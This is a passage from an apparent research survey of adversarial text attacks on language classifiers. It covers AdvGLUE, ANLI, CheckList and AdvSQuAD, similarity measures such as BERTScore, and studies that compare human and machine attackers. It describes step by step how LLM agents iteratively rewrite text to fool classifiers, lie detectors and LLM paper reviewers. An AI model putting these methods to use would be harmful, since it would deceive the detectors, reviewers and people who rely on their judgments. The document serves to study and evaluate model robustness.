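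### How close is a paraphrase?

Word-level attacks can limit the share of words they change, as AdvGLUE does with its limit of 15%. Such a limit makes no sense for a paraphrase, because the share depends on how one compares the words. In the sentence about the suffering child, only "a" changes if the two versions are treated as unordered sets of words. That is one word in nine, or 11%, which is within the limit. A position-by-position comparison counts all nine words as changed, so the same rewrite fails. If the paraphrase has a different length, there is no obvious way to line the words up.

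Counting shared words is also a poor test of meaning. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give the example "people like foreign cars". Two standard overlap measures rate "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to it than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars" is.

BERTScore instead compares the context-dependent vectors that BERT or a similar model gives to words (strictly, to tokens). Let $u_1, \dots, u_m$ be the vectors of the clean text and $v_1, \dots, v_n$ those of the changed text. Each word is matched with the most similar word on the other side:

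$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, $R$, is low if the new text omits something in the original, and precision, $P$, is low if it adds something. $F$ combines the two. Differences in word order and length are no longer a problem, and "imported" can match "foreign".

For the rewriting attacks in AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues ranked the examples by BERTScore and kept the highest-scoring ones. This method selects the closest paraphrases an attack produced, even if none were very close to the original.

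BERTScore is also an average, and one word can decide a label. Suppose a ten-word question changes only in its number, and the two numbers have a similarity of 0.90 while everything else matches perfectly. The score is 0.99. Now take the distraction "and true is true" from the table above, and suppose that the six original words match perfectly while the four added words each reach 0.60. Recall is 1, precision is 0.84 and $F$ is 0.91. The harmless addition scores lower than the changed fact. (These similarities are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any like them.)

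In one AdvGLUE example, a sentence-level attack rewrote a question about learning martial arts at 26 as "You can learn MMA at 24?" The other question in the pair asks about learning at 24. The official label is still "not equivalent", so the benchmark counts a model as fooled if it correctly labels the two questions duplicates.

Raw scores fall in a narrow band, so Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling each raw score $F$ to $(F-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If $b$ were 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 would become 0.25. How strict a minimum of 0.85 is therefore depends on whether the score has been rescaled and on which model supplied the vectors.

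### Asking a language model for the paraphrase

Chat models have made most of this machinery unnecessary. PromptAttack, the method of Xu and colleagues, includes the instructions "Paraphrase the sentence" and "Change the syntactic structure of the sentence". The second instruction does roughly what SCPN learned to do using a parser and millions of sentence pairs. A filter then checks that the rewrite keeps the original meaning.

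Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) describe a method that falls between the two in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*. They trained a paraphrase model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Their reward favours paraphrases that mislead the classifier and stay within the limits on what counts as an acceptable rewrite.

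Unguided paraphrases make weak attacks because a chat model asked to reword a sentence will usually produce clear, ordinary prose, which other models process without difficulty. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested the strongest version of PromptAttack, with its filters switched off, on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. It misled each model on at most 1.15% of the texts in each of five datasets. Recent methods have therefore returned to search, using a language model to propose each new candidate.

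*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes how such a search works in practice. The attack inspects a finite list of candidate paraphrases one at a time, and only those close enough to the original count as valid. One valid paraphrase that misleads the model is enough to prove a weakness, but if the search finds none, the model may still be vulnerable to paraphrases that weren't on the list.

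### How the new searches work

Dynamic Deceptor, the main method of Sultana and colleagues, divides the work among several language models. It needs only the target's label, with no probabilities:

1. The target model classifies the text. If it is already wrong, there is nothing to attack.
2. A second model explains what in the text probably led to that label.
3. A third turns the explanation into instructions for disguising those features.
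4. A fourth rewrites the text accordingly.
5. A fifth scores how similar the rewrite is to the original, and the target classifies it.

One underlying model can play all of these roles. If the target model still answers correctly or the rewrite is not similar enough to the original, the feedback goes into the next round, up to a maximum of eight. On GPT-4o this succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the dataset. A cheaper variant, Static Deceptor, leaves out the explanation and the tailored instructions. The rewriting model receives feedback only on whether its last attempt fooled the target and was similar enough. With GPT-4o, Static Deceptor cost 1.5 cents per text, against 7 cents for the full version.

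Using a language model instead of BERTScore to judge similarity has its own problems. Llama-3-70B gave pairs of texts scores of 1 or 2, or of 6 and above, but none in between. It also gave high scores to Static Deceptor rewrites that were much shorter than the original and kept only fragments of it. Some of these were rewrites of spam messages, which may no longer be spam without their sales pitch, so part of Static Deceptor's success against Llama is doubtful. Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as the judge.

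*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) describes an attack that rewords a scientific paper's abstract to raise the paper's score from a language model reviewer. The review scores guide the search. At each step, the attacking model writes eight paraphrases, and each receives the average of eight review scores. The next prompt lists those paraphrases with their scores and instructs the model to write one likely to score higher. After 32 steps, the program keeps the best paraphrase found. The attack uses about 2,000 reviews for a single paper, which is a lot of queries even compared with word-level attacks.

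Every candidate must have a BERTScore of at least 0.85 and a perplexity no more than 1.2 times the original's. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so the second limit removes clumsy wording. On papers in the NeurIPS conference format, which has a six-point scale, the original abstracts averaged 2.3, and the same number of paraphrases written without feedback averaged 2.5. The guided search reached between 2.9 and 4.8, depending on the attacking model and what it could read. A large rise is an error even though there is no "right" score to flip, because the research in the papers stayed the same.

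Other attacks use far fewer attempts. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) uses two agents, one to rewrite the text and one to revise the first agent's instructions after a failure. The agents can query the target up to ten times and learn only whether each rewrite fooled it. A separate check ensures that the rewrite is coherent and keeps the original meaning. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), language models get up to ten attempts to paraphrase a statement so that a lie-detection classifier misclassifies it. Each prompt contains the earlier attempts and the classifier's feedback on them.

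All these methods keep what they learn in the prompt and start over with the next text. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the attacker by reinforcement learning on the target's responses, so what it learns carries over from one text to another. The attack lowered accuracy on NLI to 2% within 20 queries. Against models that generate their answers, it beat a strong optimisation-based attack in four of six settings. The 20 queries don't include those made to the target during training.

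### Adding something irrelevant

StressTest applies fixed changes and never consults a model while making them. Its guarantee comes from logic. If $p$ is the premise and $T$ is a statement that is always true, then "$p$ and $T$" is true exactly when $p$ is, so adding $T$ to either sentence of an NLI pair cannot change how they relate. Naik and colleagues wrote three additions, each aimed at one of the errors they had seen:

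| Addition | Where it goes | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 74.2% |
| "and true is true" | end of the hypothesis | 47.2% |
| "and false is not true" | end of the hypothesis | 39.5% |
| "and true is true", five times | end of the premise | 48.2% |

Random guessing would score 33%. All six models in the study scored lower with "and false is not true" than with "and true is true". The phrases differ in length by only one word, so the "not" probably causes most of the extra drop. The fivefold repetition tests whether a long premise distracts the model. Wang and colleagues say that in AdvGLUE all three additions go on the hypothesis, in which case the repetition would test the effect of a long hypothesis instead.

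Appending a tautology leaves the original text unchanged, so there is no paraphrase to check for similarity. The addition doesn't change the correct label, but it can sound unnatural. Thorne and Vlachos point out that "and true is true" is correct but unlikely to appear in everyday language.

CheckList adds random web links and usernames to a text, again by a fixed rule. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) call this an invariance test in *Beyond Accuracy*. It measures how often the model's answer changes after an edit that should make no difference. The test can run on unlabelled text because it doesn't compare the model's answers with correct ones. It also counts a change from wrong to right as a failure, which neither of the usual attack success rates does.

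One study added a link or username to the end of tweets to airlines, such as "@pi9QDK" after "@JetBlue that selfie was extreme". This changed the predicted sentiment for 7.4% to 24.8% of tweets across three commercial sentiment services, BERT and RoBERTa. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed it for 3.8% to 10.4%, and changed fewer predictions than the link or username on all five systems. Neither test searched for the changes most likely to fool a model, so this is a fairer comparison of word-level and sentence-level changes than most, though it covers only one kind of typo.

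Links and usernames are normal in tweets but look stranger in AdvGLUE, where a random link follows a question about the population of the Dutch Republic. Wang and colleagues kept distractions out of the duplicate-question task, because adding text to one question might affect whether the two still mean the same thing.

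## How do people write text that fools a model, and do they beat programs at it?

AdvGLUE contains 747 human-crafted items, 15% of the test set. Wang and colleagues took them from four older collections, which differ widely in how much of the text people wrote.

| Collection | What people wrote | Role of a model | Items in AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | every hypothesis in full | answers after each try | 193 |
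| CheckList | templates and word lists | may suggest words for the lists | 303 |
| StressTest (numbers) | rules for changing numbers | its past errors suggested the topic | 194 |
| AdvSQuAD | rules, fake answers and corrections | may decide which finished sentence to use | 57 |

ANLI is the only one of the four in which a person wrote each item. In the other three, a program assembled the sentences from parts that people supplied, so "human-crafted" often describes an item's design better than its wording.

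### ANLI: writing against a model

In *Adversarial NLI*, by Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), crowdworkers played a game against a model. Each worker received a short passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. After each try, the worker saw the probability the model assigned to each label. The game ended when the model made a mistake or the worker ran out of tries (five in the first round, ten in later ones). Workers who succeeded then explained why the model had probably failed.

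When a worker wrote a hypothesis that misled the model, at least two other people checked its label, and a third broke any tie. The worker earned a bonus if the checkers confirmed the label. After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new items to the training data, trained a stronger model and started again.

| Round | Target model | Passages | Hypotheses that misled it | Misled it and passed the check | Average tries |
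|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, also trained on round 1 | Wikipedia | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, instructions | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

These percentages count every hypothesis, including failed attempts, so they look low compared with success rates per text. We can't attribute the large drop after round 1 to retraining alone, because the target model also changed from BERT to the stronger RoBERTa. The model type stayed the same between rounds 2 and 3, and the confirmed rate on Wikipedia passages fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%.

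The checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent successes in round 1 and about half in rounds 2 and 3. People trying to trick a model evidently often write examples whose labels other people dispute. Checkers can disagree even about confirmed items. In one passage, melee weapons were described as being for hand-to-hand combat, "by contrast with ranged weapons", and the hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The official answer is "contradiction", but one of the three checkers chose "neutral".

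A clearer example is a passage about Roberto Javier Mora García, a Mexican newspaper editor, which mentioned his assassination. The worker wrote "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral", and the worker guessed that it had not recognised "laid waste". The item tests whether a model can connect an idiom with a plain word for the same event. (English speakers usually lay waste to cities, so the idiom is a little strange here for people too.)

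ANLI tests several abilities. Nie and colleagues had 500 items from each round labelled by type of reasoning, and an item could have several labels. On average, 58% needed outside knowledge or reasoning from facts. Numbers, mostly dates and ages, featured in 38% of the round 1 items but became much less common by round 3, when workers relied more on word meanings, wordplay and ordinary logic such as negation. Williams, Thrush and Kiela later labelled all three development sets by hand in finer detail to find which kinds of inference are most common and which are hardest for models (*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, 2020).

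The test sets contain only confirmed errors, so the BERT model from round 1 scores zero on that round's items by design. RoBERTa scored about 20% on each of the two sets that workers wrote to fool it, while BERT, trained on nearly the same data, scored about 33% on both. BERT is the weaker model, and 33% is no better than guessing, but it had an advantage because those items weren't selected for its mistakes.

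### CheckList and StressTest: writing patterns

People using CheckList write templates instead of single sentences. One template from Ribeiro and colleagues is "I *negation* *positive verb* the *thing*", with a list of words for each gap. The lists might contain "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing. A program fills in every combination, which here gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all negative. RoBERTa can suggest words for a gap, which the person then sorts into positive, negative and neutral.

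The only CheckList templates AdvGLUE uses are those on negation and the order of events. A typical time-order item for sentiment analysis is "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." The right answer is "positive" because the present opinion should prevail. For duplicate questions, one template asks whether it is unhealthy to eat after 10pm and whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm, and the model has to label these as different questions. An example of a negation item is "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

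Nobody searches for fillings that fool a particular model, so the same template can fool one model often and another rarely. Sentences with the negation at the end, like the one about the plane, misled three commercial sentiment services at least 90% of the time but RoBERTa only 7% of the time. Failures on a template are easy to interpret because the sentences are short and differ in only a few words. That similarity also makes a hundred sentences from one template much weaker evidence than a hundred sentences by different writers.

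StressTest automates more of the process. Naik and colleagues took algebra word problems, dropped the complicated ones, and split the rest into sentences. They kept about 2,500 sentences that contained a number and named a person, place or organisation, then used simple rules to produce three pairs from each. The first row below is a shortened example from their paper, and the other two apply their rules to it.

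| Right answer | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| follows | Tim has 350 pounds of cement | Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement |
| contradiction | Tim has 350 pounds of cement | Tim has less than 350 pounds of cement |
| neutral | Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement | Tim has 350 pounds of cement |

The items test whether a model can compare quantities, which is easy for people. When three annotators looked at 100 of the pairs, at least two of them called the reasoning trivial in 98 cases, and at least two agreed with the rule's label in 91.

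The construction also misleads models because the premise and hypothesis share nearly all their words, and the models of the time took a large overlap as a sign that the hypothesis follows. Naik and colleagues examined the errors that two models had in common, and in 78% of them the models wrongly answered "follows". In most of the other shared errors, the right answer was "follows", but the phrases "more than" or "less than" led the models to answer "contradiction". Naik and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this, because the crowdworkers who wrote it often used those phrases to make contradictions.

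### AdvSQuAD: a sentence that almost answers the question

For AdvSQuAD, people and a program took turns. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wanted a sentence that looked like an answer to a question about a passage but left the real answer correct. Their main method, AddSent, works as follows:

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
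2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list that Jia and Liang wrote. Here it is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the question and fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the real answer.
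5. The program adds each remaining version to the passage, queries the target model, and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

A variant called AddOneSent skips the last step and picks one of the approved sentences at random.

In the best-known example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage contains the answer, John Elway. After the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. To answer correctly, a model has to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it.

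Jia and Liang also let a program choose the distraction by itself. Their AddAny method starts with ten random common words and repeatedly goes through them, replacing each in turn with whichever common word or word from the question most damages the model's answer. The result is gibberish. The table gives average scores for four models, where 100 would mean every answer matched the right one word for word.

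| Text added to the passage | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 75.7 |
| an approved sentence, picked at random | 43.4 |
| the most damaging approved sentence | 31.3 |
| gibberish found by search | 6.7 |

The program did far more damage than the sentences that people had corrected, but this isn't a fair contest between authors. AddAny could ignore grammar and could query the model thousands of times for one passage. Choosing the worst of a few approved sentences instead of a random one already lowered the score by 12 points, with no change in who wrote them. (Human readers, for comparison, scored 92.6 on the clean passages and 89.2 with a randomly picked sentence.)

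The example also shows a different kind of error from the one most word-level attacks cause. A model that answers "Jeff Dean" has overlooked differences that matter, a weakness Jia and Liang call overstability, whereas a model that changes its answer because of a synonym has reacted to a difference that doesn't matter. The examples about eating before or after 10pm and having 350 or less than 750 pounds of cement are similar to the "Jeff Dean" case. So if a model does worse on human-crafted items than on synonym swaps, the reason may be the skill the items test rather than who wrote them. Finding out whether people are better attackers requires giving people and programs the same task.

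### Replacing words: people against four programs

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues compared human and machine word-level attacks in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They collected 170 film reviews in which crowdworkers had tried to fool a RoBERTa sentiment classifier by replacing single words, then ran four attack programs on the same reviews.

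In practice tasks, the crowdworkers fooled the classifier 80% of the time when they could write any misleading review they liked, and 86% of the time when they replaced words in an existing review without having to keep its meaning. Their success rate fell to 48.8% in the main task, where they also had to preserve meaning and grammar. Researchers in the field tried the same task and did worse than the crowdworkers.

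Other people then rated the sentiment of each altered review. The table's fourth column multiplies the second and third to estimate how often each attacker produced a review that fooled the classifier and kept its original sentiment. This is approximate because Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues left out reviews that the raters placed exactly in the middle.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Of those, kept the sentiment | Both | Queries per valid success |
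|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

People fooled the classifier more often than two of the programs did, BAE and Genetic, which evolves its replacements over many generations. But they lost this lead when only texts that kept their original sentiment counted, because raters no longer agreed with the original label in 42% of the people's successes. In those cases the classifier may have been right. TextFooler and SememePSO had far higher success rates by both measures.

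One reviewer was amazed that one of the "dullest" films they had ever seen had big stars in it. A worker changed "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind" and "dullest" to "simplest", and the classifier switched to "positive". TextFooler changed only "dullest", to "neatest", and SememePSO changed it to "deepest". Raters still considered all three versions clearly negative and fairly natural. BAE also fooled the classifier, with "one of the liest movies".

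Among successful attacks that kept the original sentiment, the human versions were not rated significantly more or less natural than those of any program. This doesn't show that they were equally natural, because only about 48 human examples met both conditions and the margins of error were wide enough to hide a moderate difference in either direction. The attackers differed more clearly in grammar. BAE added grammatical errors to 92% of the reviews and TextFooler to 57%, compared with 35% for people and 22% for SememePSO.

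People's clearest advantage seems to be that they need fewer queries, but the figure of 10.9 excludes the queries used to highlight the words that most affected the classifier's confidence on the workers' screen. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues did not count these queries. There were perhaps a couple of hundred for a long film review, which would put people close to BAE but still far below Genetic or SememePSO. People also took an average of 111 minutes for four reviews.

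### Which words people chose

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, reanalysed the same data to see how people managed with so few attempts. People and programs differed most in how common their replacement words were. Programs tended to replace a common word with a rare one, such as "annoying" with "galling". Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the programs' replacements were about 4 to 12 times rarer than the originals in the classifier's training data, while people's were less than twice as rare.

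People also chose replacements closer in meaning to the original words than every program except Genetic did. Typical close swaps were "awful" to "terrible" and "could" to "might". About 23% of the words people replaced carried sentiment, compared with 17% to 22% for the programs. Like TextFooler and SememePSO, people made more changes near the beginning and end of a review than in the middle. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin suggest that readers pay more attention to those parts, but the classifier's confidence changed by similar amounts wherever the replaced word was.

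The highlighting helped only modestly. Workers didn't start with the most influential words, though reviews in which they replaced more influential words were somewhat more likely to fool the classifier (a correlation of 0.26). Replacements after about the sixth made little difference.

People chose closer synonyms than most programs but changed the sentiment more often. The two results probably differ because the follow-up includes only reviews that had kept their sentiment, which leaves out the human attempts that changed it. Even in the reviews that kept it, some workers swapped "worst" for "best" or "love" for "hate". Programs made such swaps too, as when SememePSO changed "amazing" to "terrible". In a long review, the other sentences can outweigh one such reversal.

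### Rewriting whole statements: people against Llama

Word-for-word substitution may suit programs, since they can try thousands of combinations that a person wouldn't have the patience for. Paraphrasing gives people more freedom to change the text. In October 2026, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues published *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, an experiment in which people and a language model rewrote the same kind of text under the same instructions. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

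The texts came from Hippocorpus, a collection of short autobiographical stories. Some writers described events they had experienced, while others invented a story from a summary of someone else's experience. Pfründer and colleagues trained the target model, ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to tell the true stories from the invented ones, and it was right 78% of the time. For the attacks, they used only stories that it classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, so that no attacker could succeed by slightly changing a borderline case.

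Each attacker received one story and had to rewrite it so that a true story looked invented or an invented one looked true. The rewrite had to keep the meaning, sound natural, and stay within 20 words of the original length. Attackers could try up to ten times and saw the classifier's new label and confidence after each attempt. The language model was Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, which Pfründer and colleagues chose because it had done better overall than Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 at this task.

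Both sides began with 330 attack sequences, each consisting of one attacker's attempts on one story.

| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences collected | 330 | 330 |
| Removed: failed attention checks | 37 | – |
| Removed: a rewrite was too short | – | 52 |
| Removed: lost the original meaning | 70 | 0 |
| Sequences analysed | 223 | 278 |

To check meaning, 349 other people rated from 1 to 5 how realistically a text followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. The originals averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and the human rewrites 3.15. Pfründer and colleagues then removed human rewrites, lowest-rated first, until there was no longer strong evidence that the human group scored below the originals. This brings the groups' average ratings closer together, but it doesn't show that each remaining rewrite kept its meaning. By this standard, people failed the validity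 requirement in nearly a quarter of the sequences that reached this check, before any comparison of success rates.

| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True story made to look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Invented story made to look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Attempts needed, true to invented | 4.70 | 3.87 |
| Attempts needed, invented to true | 4.21 | 2.39 |

"Attempts needed" is the average number of attempts before the attacker reached the largest change in the classifier's confidence. People needed 4.45 attempts and Llama 3.04 across both directions, but the difference was significant only when the goal was to make an invented story look true. Pfründer and colleagues had expected people to be more efficient than Llama. When they counted attempts until the label first changed, in successful attacks only, they found no significant difference between the two.

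The overall success rates don't show any of this. People succeeded in 117 of 223 sequences (52%) and Llama in 150 of 278 (54%). Llama's rate was raised by its having more invented stories than true ones, since it did better on the invented ones. With equal numbers of each, people would have led by 52% to 47%.

Pfründer and colleagues also measured how well the classifier could still rank the stories, using AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true story as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen invented one. A score of 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.86 before the attacks, 0.77 after Llama's and 0.59 after the human ones. Llama made nearly every story look true, but the true stories still tended to look truer than the invented ones. People made some stories look more true and others less true, which made the ranking much less accurate.

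### Why Llama could only make stories look true

Pfründer and colleagues compared the originals with the rewrites on 30 measures of language. Some come from reality monitoring theory, which holds that memories of real events contain more sensory detail and context and fewer traces of thinking, such as "I suppose". When people wanted a story to look true, they used fewer words about thinking, and their rewrites scored higher on the combined measure of reality monitoring. When they wanted it to look invented, they did the opposite. Llama's rewrites shifted towards "true" on both measures, whichever the goal.

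They call this a truth default and suggest a possible cause. Developers train chat models to be helpful and honest, and in practice honesty mostly means factual accuracy. A model may therefore equate lying with false content and never learn how a made-up story differs in style from a remembered one. On this account, people know something about how lies sound, even though they are bad at explaining it or at spotting lies. One participant described trying to sound callous by writing that a neighbour had "dropped dead" instead of "passed away".

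A second experiment tested whether any paraphrase would have had the same effect as Llama's attacks. Llama paraphrased the stories again, but this time its instructions didn't mention lies or a classifier. The table compares these plain paraphrases with Llama's first attempts in the main experiment.

| | Told to fool the classifier | Told only to paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Invented story now looks true | 53.8% | 35.4% |
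| True story now looks invented | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The instruction to fool the classifier added 18 points, so Llama did more than reword. But ordinary rewording had already made more than a third of the invented stories look true, a result that depends as much on the classifier as on Llama. If the classifier learned to recognise invented stories by certain traces in the wording, any thorough rewrite would remove some of them. Adding such traces to a true story is harder, because the attacker has to know what they are.

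The other two language models show the same pattern as Llama. Gemma 4 lowered the classifier's confidence by 46 points on average for invented stories and 10 for true ones, and Qwen 3 by 35 and 17. The contrast with people would have been smaller with Qwen 3 than with Llama. All three models worked from a plain instruction with no examples, and none ran the kind of large search that other paraphrase attacks use. A model that had seen a few invented stories, or could try hundreds of candidates, might do much better at making true stories look false.

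The claim that people understand deception has less support than the success rates. Pfründer and colleagues acknowledge that, because they tested only one classifier, they can't tell whether people used real signs of lying or just happened to find features this classifier relied on. Their supplementary tests make the second possibility hard to dismiss. On four other collections of true and deceptive text, from hotel reviews to court testimony, the same classifier was right only 51% to 59% of the time, so most of what it had learned from Hippocorpus was not a general sign of lying.

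### Authorship with the unit held fixed

When people and programs change the same unit of text, neither consistently does better. At the word level, the choice of program matters more than the choice between person and program. TextFooler succeeded about twice as often as the crowdworkers, while BAE and Genetic did slightly worse than the crowdworkers before the sentiment check and slightly better after it. At the sentence level, the result depends on which wrong answer the attacker wants. Llama beat people by 38 points on invented stories, but people beat Llama by 48 points on true ones.

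The experiments also give little support to the idea that human-written attacks are more valid. Pfründer and colleagues summarise the earlier word-replacement study as showing that human changes stayed valid more often, but that study's sentiment figures show the reverse, 58% for people against 82% to 93% for programs. In their own experiment, too, human rewrites drifted further from the original meaning than Llama's. People who get live feedback from a classifier seem tempted to keep editing until its label changes, even when the instructions forbid altering the meaning. ANLI addressed this by paying other people to check every successful attack.

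Both targets were classifiers fine-tuned for a single task and small by current standards; the RoBERTa model has 125 million parameters. The writers could also see the classifier's confidence after each attempt, which an ordinary user of a chat model can't. Neither experiment measures how well people would do against a large chat model, but both make it unlikely that AdvGLUE's human-crafted items are hard simply because people wrote them.

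## Does the changed text keep its meaning, and do readers notice?

Papers on adversarial text often call a good attack "imperceptible", a word from image recognition. The word merges three properties: validity (whether the original label still applies), naturalness (whether the text reads like ordinary writing) and visibility (whether readers can tell that something has changed). Visibility depends heavily on whether readers have the original for comparison.

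A change can have one of these properties without the others. The first two examples in the table come from *The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2)*, a page of sample items from AdvGLUE. The third comes from *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which altered scientific papers to raise their scores from language model reviewers.

| Change | Meaning kept? | Reads naturally? | Visible without the original? |
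|---|---|---|---|
| "bubble up" to "bybble up" | yes | as a slip of the keyboard | yes |
| "far less funny" to "far smaller funny" | yes, with some goodwill | no | yes |
| "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery" | no | yes | no |

BERT-ATTACK swapped in the word "explicit", which changed the sentence's technical claim, but someone who had never seen the original paper would have no reason to question the word. The sentences BERT-ATTACK changed in these papers had an average BERTScore of 0.98 against the originals, so a similarity check would probably miss the swap too.

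Whether it matters that readers notice the changes depends on the purpose of the text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, have in mind fake news and phishing, which must get past a filter and then convince a person. Such text fails if it reads like machine output. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, want to test how models cope with real users. Because real users mistype, the paper would keep a sentence containing "chancs" and "takke" even though anyone can see the errors. Both papers still require the changed text to be valid.

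### How AdvGLUE filtered its examples

For AdvGLUE, Wang and colleagues ran the automated attacks on items from GLUE's development sets, using three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. An example then had to pass four tests:

1. **Transfer.** Text made against one surrogate had to mislead the other two as well.
2. **Size of change.** The 15% limit applied to word-level attacks and the BERTScore ranking to rewrites.
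3. **Agreement.** Five crowdworkers labelled the text, and at least four had to give the same answer.
4. **Label.** That answer had to be the original label.

To qualify, the crowdworkers had to label at least 85% of 20 clean examples correctly. Of the 100 who tried each task, between 33 and 70 qualified.

Wang and colleagues report a raw success rate for each attack and a "curated" one, which counts a success only if the example ended up in the finished set. Both are averages over the three surrogates.

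| Attack | Family | Sentiment, raw | Sentiment, curated | NLI (MNLI), raw | NLI (MNLI), curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | word | 88.08% | 8.85% | 69.35% | 8.94% |
| TextFooler | word | 95.38% | 8.97% | 61.50% | 1.55% |
| SememePSO | word | 89.08% | 8.29% | 78.45% | 3.48% |
| BERT-ATTACK | word | 39.77% | 4.04% | 65.02% | 2.58% |
| CompAttack | word | 31.91% | 4.02% | 68.58% | 3.11% |
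| T3 | sentence | 97.69% | 10.45% | 91.23% | 3.41% |
| SCPN | sentence | 65.37% | 6.88% | 87.73% | 6.75% |
| AdvFever | sentence | 0.57% | 0.23% | 2.25% | 0.30% |

After curation, no attack had a success rate above 11% on any of the five tasks. The ranking also changed. On MNLI, T3 and SCPN had the highest raw success rates, but after curation TextBugger, which uses typos, was ahead, and T3 fell to about the level of SememePSO.

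Neither automated family has a clear lead in curated success. Averaged over the five tasks, the rate is 4.9% for the word-level attacks and 4.0% for the sentence-level ones. Without AdvFever, the sentence-level average rises to 5.7%, which puts that family ahead. AdvFever hardly ever misled a model, probably because its rules apply only to sentences that fit its templates.

### Why nine in ten examples disappeared

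The AdvGLUE paper's summary overstates what people found when it says that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators. Wang and colleagues also published a breakdown for the word-level attacks, which the table averages over the five tasks.

| Attack | Failed to transfer | Changed too many words | Rejected by people | Kept | Share of what people saw that they rejected |
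|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 53% | 31% | 6% | 10% | 37% |
| TextFooler | 61% | 21% | 12% | 6% | 66% |
| CompAttack | 49% | 27% | 16% | 8% | 67% |
| SememePSO | 53% | 27% | 14% | 6% | 70% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 58% | 23% | 13% | 6% | 70% |

The automatic filters had removed about 80% of the examples before anyone read them. An example's failure to transfer to another model is not evidence that its meaning changed, since text that misleads BERT but not RoBERTa may still be a good adversarial example for BERT. TextFooler's fall from 61.50% to 1.55% on MNLI came mostly from the filters, which discarded 89% of its examples there, while people rejected another 8%.

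People rejected about two thirds of the examples they saw from every word-level attack except TextBugger, even though these examples all had few changes. The transfer filter may have raised this rate. If a swap turns a negative review into a positive one, every competent model will change its answer, so the example transfers easily.

Some rejections also reflect ordinary disagreement. On clean MNLI items, the qualified workers were individually right 80% of the time. If they erred independently, at least four out of five would choose the right label for only about three quarters of those items.

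Wang and colleagues measure disagreement with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

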